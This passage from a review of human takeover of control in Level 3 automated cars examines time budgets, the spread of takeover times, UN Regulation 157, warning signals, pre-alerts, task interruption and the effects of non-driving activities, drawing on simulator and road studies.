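| Experiment | Time budgets (seconds) | Mean takeover times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
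| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

Drivers usually take longer when they have longer, but not always, and the increase is much smaller than the extra time on offer.

### Why drivers given longer take longer

One explanation is urgency. In many experiments a short time budget means the obstacle is already close, so the driver can see why she has to act. With a longer budget she may look up, see nothing wrong and go back to what she was doing. Kinnear and colleagues report that some drivers use all the time available before taking full control, sometimes to finish a task. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. A driver who takes over in 4 seconds may have been unable to do it in 3,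 or may have seen no reason to hurry.

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, come close to isolating the effect of motivation on takeover time. They gave 37 people in a simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over, with a countdown on the screen and no hazard ahead. On average, participants pressed the button after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds, respectively. The road and the task were no harder with the longer time budgets, so participants mostly chose to take the extra second. Over this range, each additional second of budget added only about 0.13 seconds to the takeover time, and drivers kept the rest as a margin.

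A driver who takes longer to take over may be using the time well. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds' warning decided faster than drivers given 7 but generally drove worse afterwards. A carmaker that warned drivers later could therefore shorten its average takeover time while making its cars more dangerous.

Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget by adding a buffer to the takeover time the car predicts for the particular driver and situation. They subtracted takeover times from the budgets recommended in earlier experiments and got an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. That average buffer depends heavily on which budgets researchers chose to test. Liang and colleagues' table includes nine experiments that compared several budgets, and in six of them the researchers recommended the longest budget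 they had tried. In four of those six, the longest budget was at most 8 seconds and only 3 or 4 seconds longer than the alternative.

The review also describes an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows and then get worse once it is longer than necessary. The improvement is well supported. The concern about longer budgets is that a driver who sees no reason for an early request will take it for a false alarm, and that handing over early wastes automated driving. However, older people in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. An early request takes a little working time from a driver who is writing an e-mail, but a late one could cause a crash.

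### Why averages mislead

A budget of 5 seconds can be too short for some drivers even when the mean takeover time is 2.72 seconds. Takeover times have a long right tail, because nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second but some people take very long. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when drivers had no deadline.

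A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a convenient way to show what such a tail does. Take a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.45 on the log scale. These numbers are illustrative, but they give a mean of 2.77 seconds, close to the pooled figure, and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, which is typical of the experiments. The share of drivers who need more than t seconds is

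1 − Φ(ln(t/2.5)/0.45)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For t = 5, the fraction inside the brackets is 1.54 and the share is about 6 percent. Some 2.6 percent need more than the 6 seconds that Bryant Walker Smith named as a minimum, 1.1 percent need more than 7, and 0.1 percent need more than 10.

A modest slowdown can greatly increase the share of drivers who take too long to respond. If a more absorbing task or heavier traffic raises the median to 3.5 seconds and the log standard deviation stays the same, 21 percent of drivers need more than 5 seconds, and 1 percent need more than 10. This 40 percent increase in the median raises the share who miss a 10-second deadline about tenfold. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times rise together across studies, so this kind of slowdown is realistic.

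A smooth curve probably still understates the problem, since it assumes that everyone responds eventually. In a second experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, 29 people received takeover requests 7 seconds before a collision and missed 18 out of 232, or 8 percent, while the illustrative curve predicts 1 percent. Many researchers leave missed requests out of the average, which makes the drivers look faster than they were. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their pooled data consist of study means, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that their analysis did not look at how well anyone drove.

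### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems that drive in one lane of a motorway. It calls the takeover request a transition demand. According to Kinnear and colleagues, the original text, which the UN adopted in June 2020, covered speeds up to 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

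The car must issue a transition demand for planned events, such as a motorway exit, and for unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It must also issue one if a sensor fails, if the driver leaves the seat or unbuckles, or if checks of her readiness suggest she can't respond. When it issues the demand, the car immediately switches off any screens she was using for something else. If she doesn't react, it must escalate the warning within 4 seconds, for example by adding sound or shaking the seat.

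The driver has at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. If she still hasn't responded, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which in the 2020 text means stopping in its lane. If the car or the system fails severely, the manoeuvre can begin without this wait.

In 10 seconds a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Firm but ordinary braking, at 3 metres per second squared, takes another 46 metres to stop the car from 60 km/h and another 217 metres from 130 km/h. If a request goes unanswered for 10 seconds and the car then brakes to a stop, it travels about 213 metres altogether from the lower speed and 578 metres from the higher one.

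The regulation now allows the higher speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the amended 01 series took effect on 4 January 2023, raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes and minimum risk manoeuvres. The copy of the regulation at MarkLines, a car-industry information service, still requires the car to be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond. It also makes the system responsible for every situation while active, including failures.

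That last requirement matters most at high speed. A car's sensors may detect a stationary lorry only a few hundred metres ahead, which at 130 km/h is too late for a 10-second request followed by a gentle stop. The car has to brake or steer around the lorry by itself, whether or not the driver has looked up. Many experiments instead give people 5 or 7 seconds before a collision and rely on them to avoid it. This is a harsher handover than the regulation allows in normal operation, so the collision rates in these experiments are a poor forecast for approved cars. They are a better guide to what happens if a car fails to avoid the obstacle itself.

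In January 2026, a UN working party considered proposals to amend Regulation 157 and ten other regulations to suit vehicles with automated driving systems more generally, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A separate UN regulation on those systems underlies the proposals.

### Sound, light, vibration and speech

A light or an icon works only if the driver is looking near it, and a driver using a laptop usually isn't. Sound reaches her wherever she looks, although headphones or a loud call can mask it. Vibration in the seat doesn't compete with her screen or her call, but she can feel it only if her body is touching the seat, and it can't easily convey what is wrong.

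Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested every combination of the three in a simulator, and the 2026 review lists their mean takeover times in seconds:

| Signal | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Vibration only | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| Sound only | 2.32 | 2.23 |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 | 1.88 |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 | 2.05 |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 | 1.97 |
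| All three | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Drivers responded most slowly to the visual signal alone, which agrees with the pooled results of Zhang and colleagues. Relative to vibration, sound did worse during the video than during the phone call, though the differences are small compared with the spread between drivers of about a second. Drivers responded roughly 0.4 to 0.5 seconds faster to a pair of signals than to a visual signal alone. Adding the third signal did not clearly make them faster. It more likely helps because a driver who misses one signal may notice another.

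Speech can convey what the driver should do or why, but it takes time. At 150 words a minute, a five-word sentence lasts 2 seconds, most of an average takeover time. Forster, Naujoks and colleagues (2017), in *Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation*, had 17 drivers read a magazine in a simulator until the car announced a coming takeover, with either a tone alone or a tone and a spoken message. When the message included speech, drivers put the magazine down and took hold of the wheel sooner, though they did not look up sooner. They also preferred it to the tone alone. The best use of speech seems to be a few words of explanation after a tone that gets the driver's attention, provided there are seconds to spare.

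### Adapting the request to the driver

A car could adjust the timing and form of its takeover requests to suit the driver and the situation. A time budget of 7 seconds can be too long at 80 km/h and about right between 100 and 130 km/h, according to Tanshi and Söffker (2022), as cited by Liang and colleagues. An adaptive car would use the traffic, the driver's task and sensor estimates of her readiness to predict how long she needs, and then add a buffer.

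The prediction is partly circular, because a longer budget slows the driver's response. Data from Gomaa and colleagues suggest that this is manageable. If a driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond with a 4-second budget, a car designed to leave a 6-second buffer would set the budget at 8.7 seconds. The driver would then take about 3.4 seconds, leaving a buffer of 5.3 seconds, a little short of the target. A more serious limit is that the car can lengthen the budget only for events it can predict, such as a motorway exit minutes ahead, and not for a sensor failure.

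Gomaa and colleagues also studied where the warning should appear. The 29 participants did one of two tasks on a tablet, typing the names of cities or finding an L among rotated Ts. They had to press a button when they noticed a warning icon, which appeared either on the windscreen, in their line of sight, or on a second tablet to the right of the wheel. On average they took 2,839 milliseconds to respond while typing and 2,528 while searching, a difference that was not statistically significant. They missed 11 requests while typing and 7 while searching.

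The icon's position mattered more. People missed 15 requests when it was on the lower display and only 3 when it was on the windscreen. Among the requests they noticed, they responded less than 0.2 seconds faster to those on the windscreen. Counting each missed request as 7 seconds increased the difference to 0.6 seconds and made it statistically significant. People also steered more smoothly after a windscreen warning.

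The paper proposes rules for an adaptive system based on these results, but the system was not built or tested. Some of the rules fit the data, such as a longer budget in complex surroundings. Another rule recommends short budgets and the lower display for hazardous events in simple surroundings, but the data suggest the opposite. In the simple environment of the display experiment, the windscreen warning was 0.75 seconds faster, and designers should be least willing to accept more missed warnings when an event is hazardous.

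### Warnings before the request

A pre-alert is an early notice that the driver will need to take over. It requires no immediate action, so the driver can finish a sentence and look around before the time limit starts. In *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) had people do a phone task in a simulator and played some of them a pre-alert well before the takeover request, either repeated bursts of sound or pulses that grew more urgent. With a pre-alert, people looked at the road more before the handover and stopped their phone task earlier, and the handovers were safer. The increasingly urgent pulses seemed especially promising because they indicated how much time was left.

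Pre-alerts suit predictable events. When the driver might have to take over but it isn't certain, a car can issue a monitoring request, which only asks her to look at the road. *Beyond Mere Take-Over Requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 41 people in a simulator. Twelve seconds before a zebra crossing, the car asked them to look at the road, and 7 seconds later it requested a takeover only if pedestrians were crossing. For comparison, the same people drove with a takeover request alone, issued 5 seconds before a potential collision.

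After a monitoring request, people responded to the takeover request faster and kept a longer minimum time-to-collision than they did without one. They also reported less workload and more trust. The takeover request came 5 seconds before the pedestrians in both cases, so the response improved because the monitoring request gave people 7 seconds to prepare.

The researchers then ran a drive in which people received a monitoring request but no takeover request, although pedestrians were in the road. People tended to respond later than when they received a takeover request. They were looking at the danger and apparently waiting for that request before acting. A driver who learns that a takeover request always follows when she has to intervene may supervise less well after a monitoring request.

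Monitoring requests also use up the attention that Level 3 is meant to free. If only one in 20 leads to a takeover, the driver interrupts her work 19 times for nothing and will probably begin to ignore the requests. Vibration could in theory keep her informed without making her look up. Pandey (2021) tested this in *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis that appeared online in March 2026. In the test, 134 students played the game Fruit Ninja on a phone while a simulated Level 4 car drove. Half wore an armband that buzzed in a different pattern for each of five events ahead, such as an accident, a traffic jam or an animal on the road.

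Students with the armband identified 4.33 of the five events on average, and those without it identified 3.25. The armband group looked up at the road 36 times during the drive, compared with 134 for the other group, and their game scores were no worse. They rated the buzzing as not very disruptive. The pattern for roadworks did less well than the others, and in an earlier test people had confused it with the pattern for an animal.

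This shows that people can learn a small vocabulary of vibrations and use it while busy. The experiment didn't test whether they would take over better, because nobody took over. A student who knows that an accident lies ahead still doesn't know which lane is blocked or whether a car is beside her. She also saw much less of the road with the armband, and her 98 fewer looks would give her fewer chances to notice if a pattern were wrong or missing. The cues would work best in a car that can handle the events by itself, where knowing about them is useful to the driver but not necessary. They need more proof in a car that she might have to drive.

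### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all of these takeover times come from simulators. Participants may respond more slowly there because nobody can get hurt, but they know that requests are coming, often every few minutes, and practice makes them faster. A real Level 3 driver might go weeks without an unplanned request, and becomes less likely to expect one with every uneventful trip.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared how quickly drivers resumed control in a simulator and on the road when there was no emergency. Twenty-six people used the simulator, and 12 drove a Tesla Model S on a public motorway. The drivers on the road were generally faster, but the pattern of times was similar in both settings. Simulators may therefore be good for ranking designs but less good for predicting how many seconds a driver will need.

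The gap is larger in Liang and colleagues' data, where 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the pooled studies. The difference probably has more to do with the drivers than with simulators. Manufacturers' takeover reports come mostly from test drivers, whose job is to watch the road, while the pooled studies include many people who were reading or typing. A carmaker that planned for 1.14 seconds would allow too little time for drivers who are reading or typing.

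The best recent evidence from ordinary roads concerns what happens after a takeover. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, with video and vehicle data from the 10 seconds before and after each one. They excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or followed another car.

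In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The median conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted longer than 5 seconds.

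After a takeover, the time-to-collision can keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If a gap s is closing at speed c, the time-to-collision rises only when she decelerates, relative to the vehicle ahead, at more than c²/s. For a gap of 40 metres closing at 10 metres per second, that is 2.5 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, braking at half that rate is just enough to avoid hitting it. A driver who brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared will therefore stay clear, but her time-to-collision will fall from 4 seconds to about 3 before it recovers. A falling value does not prove that she drove badly, but it does mean that the danger did not end when she first braked.

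Wang and Zhou's data can't supply takeover times for Level 3. The drivers received no takeover request from which to measure a response, and in 65.6 percent of the takeovers with braking or steering they acted before the assistance switched off. Many had also contributed their own recordings from cars with openpilot, an open-source driving system, so they were probably more interested in the technology than most drivers. They were supposed to be watching the road throughout, whereas a driver who has just looked up from a laptop would know less about the gap ahead and how fast it was closing. A car that withdraws all help at the driver's first movement does so too early, both on the road and in the simulator.

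## Switching from work to driving and back

Most takeover experiments end soon after the driver takes the wheel, so they don't cover the return to work. A driver who has left an e-mail unfinished may still be thinking about it while she steers, and wants to get back to it once the car can drive itself again. For decades, psychologists have studied how people leave and return to tasks, mostly in offices and laboratories. Their findings help explain why drivers don't simply stop working when the car signals them to take over.

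### Why driving is the interruption

In *Interrupted by my car?*, Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019) treat driving as something that can interrupt other work. A Level 3 driver may spend half an hour on e-mail and two minutes at the wheel, so the car interrupts the e-mail. Research on distracted driving traditionally treats driving as the primary task and a phone call as the interruption. Janssen and colleagues avoid the words "primary" and "secondary", because these imply a ranking that drivers may not follow, and prefer descriptions such as "time-sensitive" and "safety-critical".

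Their argument that driving is the interruption concerns where the driver's attention is, not how important driving is. Laboratory findings on interruptions may not carry over completely to cars, because being slow to start the interrupting task is harmless in a typical experiment but can kill someone on the road.

Janssen and colleagues adapted a general model of interruptions by Boehm-Davis and Remington (2009) and divided the switch into ten stages. They illustrate the stages with a driver who is answering e-mail on a tablet when roadworks come up. In one version, she gets a pre-alert that she must act within 30 seconds. In the other, the alert comes only 10 seconds before the roadworks.

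| Stage | 30 seconds' notice | 10 seconds' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An alert sounds, or the driver interrupts herself | The car announces roadworks 3 km ahead | The car announces roadworks just ahead |
| 2. She first turns away from her work | She looks up from the tablet | She looks up from the tablet |
| 3. She takes in the road | She sees that two lanes merge, over 1 km ahead | She sees the roadworks but misses the merge |
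| 4. She puts the work aside | She writes the last two sentences, glancing up now and then, and sends the e-mail | She drops the tablet in the middle of the e-mail |
| 5. She takes control | She presses the button in good time | She presses the button in a hurry |
| 6. She drives | She steadies the car, then handles the merge and the roadworks | She struggles to stay in lane and brakes sharply, and only another driver's stop prevents a crash |
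| 7. She hands control back | She drives on for a while first | She does it as soon as she can |
| 8. She stops watching the road | She first checks that the car is coping | She looks away quickly |
| 9. She finds her place in her work | She opens the e-mail program between glances at the road | She rereads the whole exchange from the top |
| 10. She resumes work | She starts a new e-mail | She writes the two missing sentences |

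A late alert harms both driving and work because it gives the driver too little time to understand the road and leaves her with an unfinished e-mail. The unfinished e-mail makes her hurry back to work, where she then loses more time.

Janssen and colleagues invented both versions, so the near crash is not evidence of anything. The early alert also gives the driver far more than 20 seconds of extra time. At 130 km/h, a car takes 83 seconds to cover 3 km, so the first driver still has almost a minute before the roadworks when her 30 seconds run out. The second driver has only 10 seconds, or 361 metres, in total. Ten seconds is still several times the average takeover time, so most drivers would probably have the wheel well before the roadworks. It is easier to believe that a hurried driver might overlook the merge.

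In a third scenario, the driver herself notices that the rain is getting heavier. She finishes her e-mail, puts the tablet down, watches the road and increases the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, then goes back to work without steering. About half of the interruptions that González and Mark (2004) observed in offices were self-initiated. Nobody knows the proportion for cars. A driver who looks up on her own probably already has some idea of the traffic and can go through the remaining stages faster than one who hears an unexpected alert.

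### Interleaving and breakpoints

The older model assumed that people go through each stage once, in order. Janssen and colleagues expect drivers to interleave, going back and forth between two tasks before settling on one. The driver with 30 seconds' notice does this twice, first while she finishes the e-mail and again when the car has resumed driving and she isn't yet sure she can trust it.

Interleaving makes takeovers harder to measure. A driver's first look at the road marks stage 2 or 3, but she may look down again and type another line. Shaw and colleagues (2020) saw many drivers do this after a takeover request. To determine when a driver stopped working, a researcher has to find the last moment the driver touched or looked at her task before taking control.

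Drivers go back to the task partly because they want to reach a breakpoint, a natural pause where the task is easy to leave. Most tasks consist of smaller tasks, which can be divided further. Making a phone call involves opening an app, finding a name and choosing a number, and opening the app may involve unlocking the phone and scrolling. The best breakpoints come after the larger units. A driver who stops partway through a sentence in an e-mail has to remember how the sentence was going to end, which she doesn't have to do if she sends the e-mail first.

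Many experiments have found that people who can choose when to switch tend to do so at breakpoints. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) linked switching there to less stress, and Bailey and Iqbal (2008) linked it to lower mental workload. But people sometimes stay with a task when something else is more urgent, which psychologists call cognitive lock-up. A driver who is two sentences from the end of an e-mail may decide she has time to finish it. This does no harm if she has 30 seconds to take over the driving, but if she has only 10, it could use up the time she needs to look around.

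Janssen and colleagues therefore recommend that a Level 3 driver normally respond at once, and that the car give notice well in advance whenever it can. They mention 20 to 40 seconds as the current guess. A short interruption is better for the e-mail, but a driver who has to steer needs a long preparation. Early notice allows both, because she can prepare while she is still finishing her work.

It is less certain whether drivers would use the extra time this way. The pre-alerts in van der Heiden and colleagues' experiment did lead people to stop their phone task earlier. The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a simulator study in which drivers had 30 seconds to take over and were told to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe. They had time to finish a paragraph or a row of a sudoku, but on average they took over within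 3 to 5 seconds, whatever they had been doing. However, nobody was waiting for them to finish those tasks, and a driver with an impatient customer might well use more of the time.

A film or a long phone call has few good places to stop, while someone approving expense claims reaches one every minute or so. In a simulator study by Martelaro and colleagues (2019), people created slides and wrote documents by speech while driving, and did so safely in simple traffic. The researchers suggested dividing office work into very small tasks, such as choosing the title of one slide. Such tasks would also give a Level 3 driver frequent places to stop.

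### Finding the place again

The resumption lag is the time a person needs to get back into an interrupted task. In the roadworks example, the driver who sent her e-mail has almost no lag, while the driver who didn't has to reread the whole exchange.

According to theories of interruption, much of this lag comes from forgetting. While the driver is steering, her memory of where she was in her work decays, roughly exponentially in the models that Janssen and colleagues describe. If it halved every minute, for example, she would have 25 percent left after two minutes and about 6 percent after four. At that rate, she would forget much more between the first and fourth minutes of a takeover than between the fourth and eighth. After a long stretch at the wheel, she has to rely on what is on the screen.

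A good cue, such as a highlighted last sentence, can shorten the lag in resuming work. It may also make driving safer, since a driver who knows the cue will be there has less reason to rehearse her half-finished sentence at the wheel. A screen that goes blank at the takeover request should come back exactly as it was.

However, Brumby and colleagues (2013) found that people made fewer errors when they had to wait before resuming a task, possibly because they used the pause to work out where they were. The risk is that people may switch to a third task during a forced wait, as Gould and colleagues (2015) found.

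A driver can also remain distracted by work after she has put it away. Strayer and colleagues (2015) tested how quickly drivers responded to a side task during and after the use of an in-car device. Their responses remained slower than normal for up to 27 seconds afterwards, although using the device mostly involved looking and touching and left them nothing to remember. At 130 km/h, a car travels 975 metres in that time. The typical effect was shorter, and Janssen and colleagues wanted to see the 27-second result replicated. If the result holds, a driver who puts her work aside two seconds before she takes the wheel is still distracted for much of the critical period.

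Returning control to the car is also risky. A driver who doesn't notice that the car has resumed control may think she is still steering. It is much more dangerous if she thinks the car has resumed control when it hasn't. The car needs to make the change obvious, whoever initiated it. Even then, many drivers will sensibly watch the road for a while before they trust the car, which leaves them less time to work.

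### What commuters want to do

American workers commute for an average of about 50 minutes a day, and some 25 million of them commute for more than 90 minutes, according to census figures cited in *Multitasking while driving* (Teodorovicz, Kun and colleagues, 2022). The study, which looks at what people might do with that time, surveyed 400 knowledge workers who drive to work. Knowledge workers, such as engineers, executives and sales staff, are the people most likely to be able to work in a car, because they solve problems for a living and don't need a particular building to do it.

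The researchers used an online time-use questionnaire, which reconstructs how people spend their day and can show the order of their activities and which ones they do at the same time. It covered what the commuters already do at the wheel, in the morning and in the afternoon, and what they would like to do in a safe, highly automated car. The researchers then examined which of these tasks need the eyes and the hands.

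Drivers need their eyes and hands to take over. Someone typing on a laptop has to put it away before looking at the road and taking hold of the wheel, while someone on a hands-free call can do both straight away. What people say they would do in a car they imagine to be safe is therefore a poor guide to what they could safely do at Level 3.

Speech could let drivers do some work without using their hands. Miller and Kun (2013) examined three years of logs from about 200 police cars in which officers could use speech, a screen or ordinary switches. The officers used speech most often to query remote databases, which would otherwise require a lot of looking and typing, and operated the lights and siren by hand. But speech doesn't make the thinking easier. Conversations disturb driving more when people have to compose what they say than when they only repeat something, and dictating a difficult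 e-mail requires them to compose.

### Which tasks slow a takeover

Drivers are slowest to take back control when they are holding a device. In the pooled analysis by Zhang and colleagues, using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, compared with doing no task. Tasks without a handheld device added 0.4 seconds if they involved watching and listening, and 0.29 seconds if they involved looking and moving the hands. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect for tasks that only required listening and thinking.

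Kusch and Frank (2023) cite these figures in *Aufgabeneinflüsse auf die Übernahme aus hochautomatisierter Fahrt*, a report for the German statutory accident insurers, and ask what they mean for people who drive on business. A sales representative or a community nurse may not be free to choose what to do in an automated car, because their employer can fill the time with orders, paperwork and scheduling.

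Their own meta-analysis combined 35 results from nine simulator studies, with 463 participants, to measure safety instead of speed. Drivers who had been doing another task came closer to a collision after taking over. Their minimum time-to-collision was 1.09 seconds shorter, which is equivalent to 18 metres for a car closing on a stationary obstacle at 60 km/h, or 39 metres at 130 km/h. The standardised effect was 0.33, which is small to moderate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.63, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Nine studies were also too few to determine which kinds of task caused the effect.

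A meta-analysis of 51 experiments by Weaver and DeLucia (2020) found that drivers came closer to obstacles after tasks that needed the eyes, especially those that needed both eyes and hands. Tasks that occupied only the hands hardly changed the takeover time, which is how long drivers take to resume control, but they tended to be associated with more collisions. A carmaker that tested such tasks by takeover time alone could therefore approve some that are associated with more collisions.

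### Competing for resources or switching tasks

Most researchers explain these results with multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed. The theory holds that people have separate mental resources for perceiving, thinking and responding, and for seeing and hearing. Two tasks interfere when they need the same resource at the same time. A driver can follow a radio programme while she steers because listening mostly uses her ears and steering mostly uses her eyes and hands. Reading a message while she steers is much harder because both tasks need her eyes.

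Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, objects that this theory is about doing two things at once. It suits Level 2, but a Level 3 driver does one task and then the other, so Shi turns to research on task switching. In those experiments, people do a series of short tasks. They are slower and make more mistakes just after the task changes than when it stays the same, a difference called the switch cost.

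Shi uses a stage model by Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001) to explain why switching tasks slows people down. Any task involves recognising what is in front of you, choosing a response and making the movement. To change tasks, a person must also adopt a new goal and replace the old rules with new ones. A driver can do some of this in advance. A driver listening to an audiobook can watch the traffic and may even have chosen a response before the request to take over comes, so that she only has to move. A driver playing Tetris still has to recognise the situation and choose what to do.

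People whose task leaves their eyes free can look at the road before they are asked to take over driving. This head start might account for the whole delay that researchers typically attribute to visual tasks when they compare them with non-visual ones. To find out, an experiment would have to block everyone's view of the road before the request.

The two theories make opposite predictions about Tetris. Like driving, it requires people to watch moving shapes, judge space and respond in time. Tetris should therefore be a bad task to do before a takeover if the two tasks compete for resources, but a good one if performance depends on the switch, because switching between similar tasks is easier.

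*Using Task Switching to Explain Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) describes an experiment to decide between them. Participants sat in what they thought was a self-driving car on a test track, while a second driver controlled it from the back. For about 15 minutes at a time, participants played Tetris, watched a documentary, or read a text and typed a summary, and then took over the driving. After the last takeover, an inflatable car suddenly appeared in their lane.

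The results favored the task-switching account. Shi reports that when the earlier task resembled driving more closely, people took over sooner and kept a greater time-to-collision. However, participants played Tetris on a tablet but did the other two tasks on a convertible laptop, which may have been more awkward to put down. In the British study, people took over most slowly when they had been playing handheld Tetris, but it was also the only task they did on a handheld device. Neither experiment separates the effect of the game from the effect of the device.

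Both theories probably describe part of a real takeover. The two tasks compete while a driver is glancing between her e-mail and the road, but once she has put the e-mail aside, she only has to cope with the switch. Neither theory covers the time she needs to put away a laptop, which may be longer than the mental part of the takeover.

### Planning deliveries and summarising the news

Kusch and Frank also tested a task that resembles office work. They asked 69 people to imagine they had just joined a catering company and were travelling to customers in an automated car. On two of three simulated drives, each lasting about 40 minutes, participants planned delivery routes on a screen by dragging places into order. They could earn a bonus for correct routes and lose some of it for wrong or missing ones. On the other drive they had nothing to do. After 28 or 35 minutes, while travelling at 60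 km/h, the car gave them 8 seconds to take over because of fog, dirt on the road or moving roadworks, with a vehicle blocking the lane.

Planning made almost no difference to how fast people took over. People who had been planning pressed the button after 2.51 seconds on average, compared with 2.41 seconds without the task, and nobody took longer than 4.66 seconds. The task disappeared from the screen when the takeover request appeared, and they had nothing to put down. But they were less likely to remember the speed limit that applied during the takeover. This weak effect suggests that they acted promptly with an incomplete picture of the road.

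Participants also grew sleepier over the drive when they had nothing to do than when they were planning, though their sleepiness never reached a level that the researchers considered critical. They found planning fairly strenuous. Whether they were planning or not, they reported little sense of control, which Kusch and Frank regard as a moderate long-term health risk for people who would do this every working day.

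The car in this experiment always alerted drivers when they needed to take over, which made their task easier. An earlier study tested a version of the planning task with 37 people on a test track, both with and without such alerts. With an audible request and 10 seconds to respond, people took over in time whether or not they had been planning. When they had to notice the problem themselves from only a gradual visual change, planning raised the risk of taking over too late by 150 percent. Some drivers never reacted because they hadn't noticed anything.

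Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, had 18 drivers listen to music, watch entertainment videos, or read news and summarise it aloud in a Level 3 simulator, on a highway and on urban roads. On the highway, drivers took longest on average to take over after summarising news, but on urban roads they took longest after watching videos. The paper's conclusion that summarising news caused the longest delays therefore matches its averages only for the highway.

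The study was too small to rank the tasks, with only 12 or 13 people in each comparison after exclusions. The difference between news and video, measured against how much it varied from driver to driver, was 0.09, which is close to zero. The difference between news and music was 0.50, and between urban roads and the highway 0.68. With so few people, a simple paired test would find only the difference between road types statistically significant. Drivers described summarising the news as the most distracting task, and they looked at the road less while doing it. It probably does take more of their attention than music, but the experiment can't show that it is more distracting than video.

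### Which tasks should the rules allow?

The British study examined which activities a driver can safely do and still take over within the 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 allows. The analysis covered 87 people, 63 in a simulator at University College London (UCL) and 24 at Loughborough University. Each person did eight drives of two to four minutes, six with an activity and two without. The request to take over came either at 68 mph (109 km/h), as roadworks approached, or at 37 mph (60 km/h), as congestion cleared.

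The researchers also watched video of the drivers to see whether they had completely stopped the activity and put it away.

| Activity | Mean takeover time in seconds, Loughborough / UCL | Put away completely, Loughborough / UCL |
|---|---|---|
| None, congestion | 3.24 / 3.08 | – |
| None, roadworks | 3.58 / 3.12 | – |
| Drinking water | 3.87 / 3.11 | 87.5% / 88.1% |
| Eating pretend popcorn | 4.59 / 4.02 | 79.2% / 81.4% |
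| Reading a magazine | 4.50 / 4.33 | 95.7% / 90.3% |
| Wordsearch or sudoku | 4.67 / 4.43 | 83.3% / 79.7% |
| Film on a phone in a cradle | 4.57 / 4.28 | 43.5% / 15.5% |
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 5.25 / 4.58 | 82.6% / 12.1% |

Average takeover times are all well under 10 seconds and differ little between activities. The slowest takeovers are more worrying, since one magazine reader took 24.4 seconds and some people with nothing to put away took as long as 15. The averages don't support the Department for Transport study's claim that takeovers were quicker and more consistent after reading a magazine, and the times after reading varied about as much as those after using a phone.

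Phones differed most in what happened to them after the driver took over. Many drivers couldn't turn the game off, so it went on playing music from the passenger seat while they drove, and they kept glancing at it or tried again to stop it. Others gave up trying to pause the film and drove with it running. When these drivers took over quickly, it was partly because they hadn't finished stopping the game or film.

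The results for handheld Tetris differed widely between the two sites, at 82.6 percent against 12.1 percent. Different procedures for handing over control may explain some of the gap. At UCL, drivers took control as soon as they touched the wheel or a pedal. At Loughborough, they had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then gave them control. Having to say this may have made people put the phone down first. The sites tested different people in different simulators, so this is only a guess, but carmakers could test it cheaply.

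Drivers also looked around very little. From the request to the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they spent an average of a quarter of a second looking at the rear-view mirror and about a third of a second looking at the right-hand one. Five people never used their mirrors in any drive. Yet drivers' ratings of their own awareness didn't differ significantly between activities, so a rule that let drivers decide what was safe would rely on a judgement they make badly.

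The activities did not cause all of the drivers' problems. In the roadworks scenario at UCL, people with nothing to do took an average of 18.9 seconds to slow down as the signs required, longer than after every activity except Tetris. The activities also had no significant effect on how often drivers strayed from their lane. Banning them would not have fixed these problems, but the car could at least have shown drivers why they needed to take control, instead of displaying only an instruction to do so.

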